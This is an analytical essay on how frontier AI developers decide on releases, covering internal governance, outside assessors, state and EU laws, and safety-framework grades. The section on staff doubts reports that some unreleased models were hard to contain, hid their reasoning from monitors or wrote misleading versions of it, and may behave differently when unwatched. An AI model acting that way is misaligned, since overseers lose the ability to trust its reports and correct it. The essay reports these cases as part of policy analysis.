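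One easily overlooked claim in Clymer and colleagues' example is that the safeguards will stay switched on, and their evidence for it is mainly the developer's own promise. The August report also disclosed that contractors had used Anthropic's models without bioweapon filters for eleven months, a period covered in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The 133 million figure counts chats, not harmful answers, so it doesn't show that anyone misused the models, but it does show that a developer can test its filters thoroughly and still leave a lot of traffic outside them. Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting this itself. A safety case should include regular checks that every route to the model has the safeguards the case relies on.

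### Who decides inside the company

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company's leadership decides and may reject that recommendation, but the board of directors can reverse its decision. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) want OpenAI to remove the leadership's power to override the group.

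Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of applying its safety policy. Under version 2.2 of the policy, this officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough for release. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help it serve the public interest as well as its shareholders, provides another check. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports, and Anthropic needs its approval to choose the reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly. These powers help the Trust find out about a bad decision, but they don't let it veto a release.

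Google DeepMind's arrangements are the least clear of the three. Google's framework refers to a governance body that can accept remaining risk, but the Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body could stop a release independently of the executives.

All three companies therefore leave the first decision with people who are also responsible for revenue and competition. The companies can still decide against release, as OpenAI did in September when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. But outsiders can't tell from the final decision alone whether the safety advisers agreed with it. Companies could fix this fairly easily by announcing whenever executives overrule their advisers, even if they kept the technical reasons secret.

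Most developers do less than OpenAI and Anthropic to separate the roles. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked for a dedicated executive risk officer in twelve companies' frameworks, and only Anthropic described such a position in detail. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, who in other dangerous industries check whether a company follows its own rules.

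### Staff who doubt that models can be released safely

Employees may know about problems that a published case leaves out. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, November 24, 2026) reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The article cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates.

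According to these sources, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and in internal tests these models have been hard or impossible to contain. Some of the models hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them or wrote a misleading version of it. Some staff thought researchers could solve the problem, some wanted to use future frontier models only internally, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

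OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It also said that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security.

The sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a small or large share of each company. But other evidence supports their account. In September a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Fortune (2026). The researcher thought companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

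These doubts are mainly about models acting on their own, so they don't show that the safeguards against misuse are failing. They still affect the release decision, because a developer can't rely on a model's trained refusals if the model behaves differently when its input suggests that nobody is watching.

Anthropic's reply is also a fair objection to keeping models internal. Doing so would keep them away from most criminals, but Mills notes that unreleased models caused some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic said in its August report that its staff used Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" heavily for coding and other work, although it had no plans to release Model 2. A safety bar that applies only to public release would not cover such use.

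Six days after Mills' report, Anthropic announced its pause in general releases, as Eadicicco reported. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) instead described a delay in training. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that put this delay at six weeks or more, from November to January. A pause in releases keeps finished models from the public, while a delay in training postpones the next model and the risks of using it internally.

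Either one is a change from August, when Anthropic said that no pause on its most capable models would be necessary if it followed the safeguards in its Risk Report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### Outside assessors and what they may publish

Governments test some models before release but usually don't control the release date. Anthropic, for example, didn't have to wait for the UK's AI Security Institute to finish testing Fable 5.

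Private assessors have recently gained more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and extensive other non-public data. On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

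| Arrangement | What assessors can see | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of the August Risk Report | The private version and other internal data | Anthropic could remove non-public information; METR could disclose that it had done so |
| METR staff at Anthropic | Much of what employees see | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Material within a scope agreed with each organisation | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

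METR's review shows that an assessor can disagree in public under such terms. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research. METR could also say whether any of its findings depended significantly on redacted information. This greatly reduces the harm redactions can do, because readers at least learn that part of the reasoning is missing.

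Delayed publication is harder to offset. If an assessor finds a dangerous gap a week before launch but publishes the finding a month later, customers will already have the model. Assessors also can't examine evidence outside their agreed scope, and Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and less freedom to publish than it gives METR.

None of these published arrangements gives an assessor a veto over a release. METR can embarrass a company that ignores it. That may be quite effective if the company depends on trust, but much less so if it doesn't mind bad publicity. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that payments from developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, limited the independence of outside testing. They also noted that OpenAI had completed some external tests only after a period of broad internal use.

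### What the law requires

Laws can require a developer to publish its safety bar, or they can let an authority set the bar or block a release. As of December 2026, most laws that applied to frontier developers dealt with publication.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing the EU's Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets the Code's criteria, as Stelling and colleagues explain. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers internal use of their models. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, summarises the similar state laws that take effect at the start of 2027, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the audits that Illinois has added.

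| Law | In force | Main duties | Penalty or power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes | Signatories give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria | The European Commission may ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and may fine it for not complying |
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Fines of up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework |
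| New York, RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Publish a framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | The audits check a developer but don't approve its releases |

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act allows the Commission to have a model withdrawn. This is the clearest power over a release in the table, although the Commission would normally use it after a model is on the market.

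The state laws mostly hold a company to the bar it chose for itself, which is useful because a company can no longer publish a strict framework and quietly ignore it. But the threat of a fine for breaking its own rules also gives a company a reason to write rules it is unlikely to violate. If one company promises to withhold a model after any universal jailbreak and another promises to "consider appropriate action", only the first is likely to break its promise. Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation under SB 53 is still legally unclear. The Illinois audits may help if auditors treat vagueness as a fault and don't only check whether a company kept its promises.

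The US government has also blocked a release without any published bar, when it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5. According to the Future of Life Institute, similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. Investors and executives told Axios (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026) that they wanted rules instead of case-by-case decisions. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Siméon Campos, one of Stelling's co-authors, warned that if regulators set fixed benchmarks, companies might try to game them. A government that uses benchmarks therefore has the difficult task of continually changing the questions while keeping the safety standard the same.

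Congress had three major proposals for frontier AI in early December, none of which had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before an advanced model is released.

### How reviewers grade the frameworks

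Two organisations have graded the companies' safety frameworks, and both gave low marks. For the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, seven experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The experts saw the same evidence, but each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the area grades.

| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
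|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The institute based these grades mostly on public documents and stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, before the release of Fable 5 or Astra. The overall grades also cover matters well beyond misuse, such as military work and plans for controlling far more capable AI, so the framework grades are more relevant here.

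Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI used a more detailed method, scoring twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The scores measure what a company has committed to in writing, so they could be too low for a careful company that publishes little and too high for one that doesn't keep its promises.

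Both studies rate Anthropic's framework as the best, but still weak. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to grade the frameworks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent studies would provide. But the main criticisms don't depend on the scores. The frameworks seldom contain numerical limits, and they often leave it unclear who can stop a release.

Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. They also found that a company would score 54% if it matched the best existing practice among its peers on each criterion. The gap between this combined score and the median was widest in governance, at 75% versus 20%. Appointing a risk officer or saying who has a veto doesn't require a scientific breakthrough, so inexperience is a poor excuse for low governance scores.

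The institute's reviewers were especially critical of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause. Anthropic's main answer came earlier, when it rewrote its policy in February and argued that one company could not meet the strictest standards alone. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Readers therefore have reason to check the grades against the evidence the institute publishes with them, but the reviewers' views don't explain a finding that a framework is missing.

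Mistral objected that the index penalises open-weight developers. It told Axios that its customers can build in the safety controls they need. That helps a hospital that wants to add its own protections, but a criminal who downloads the same model can leave them out. Mistral also told Axios that a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone is also a risk, which is a good argument for outside scrutiny of every developer.
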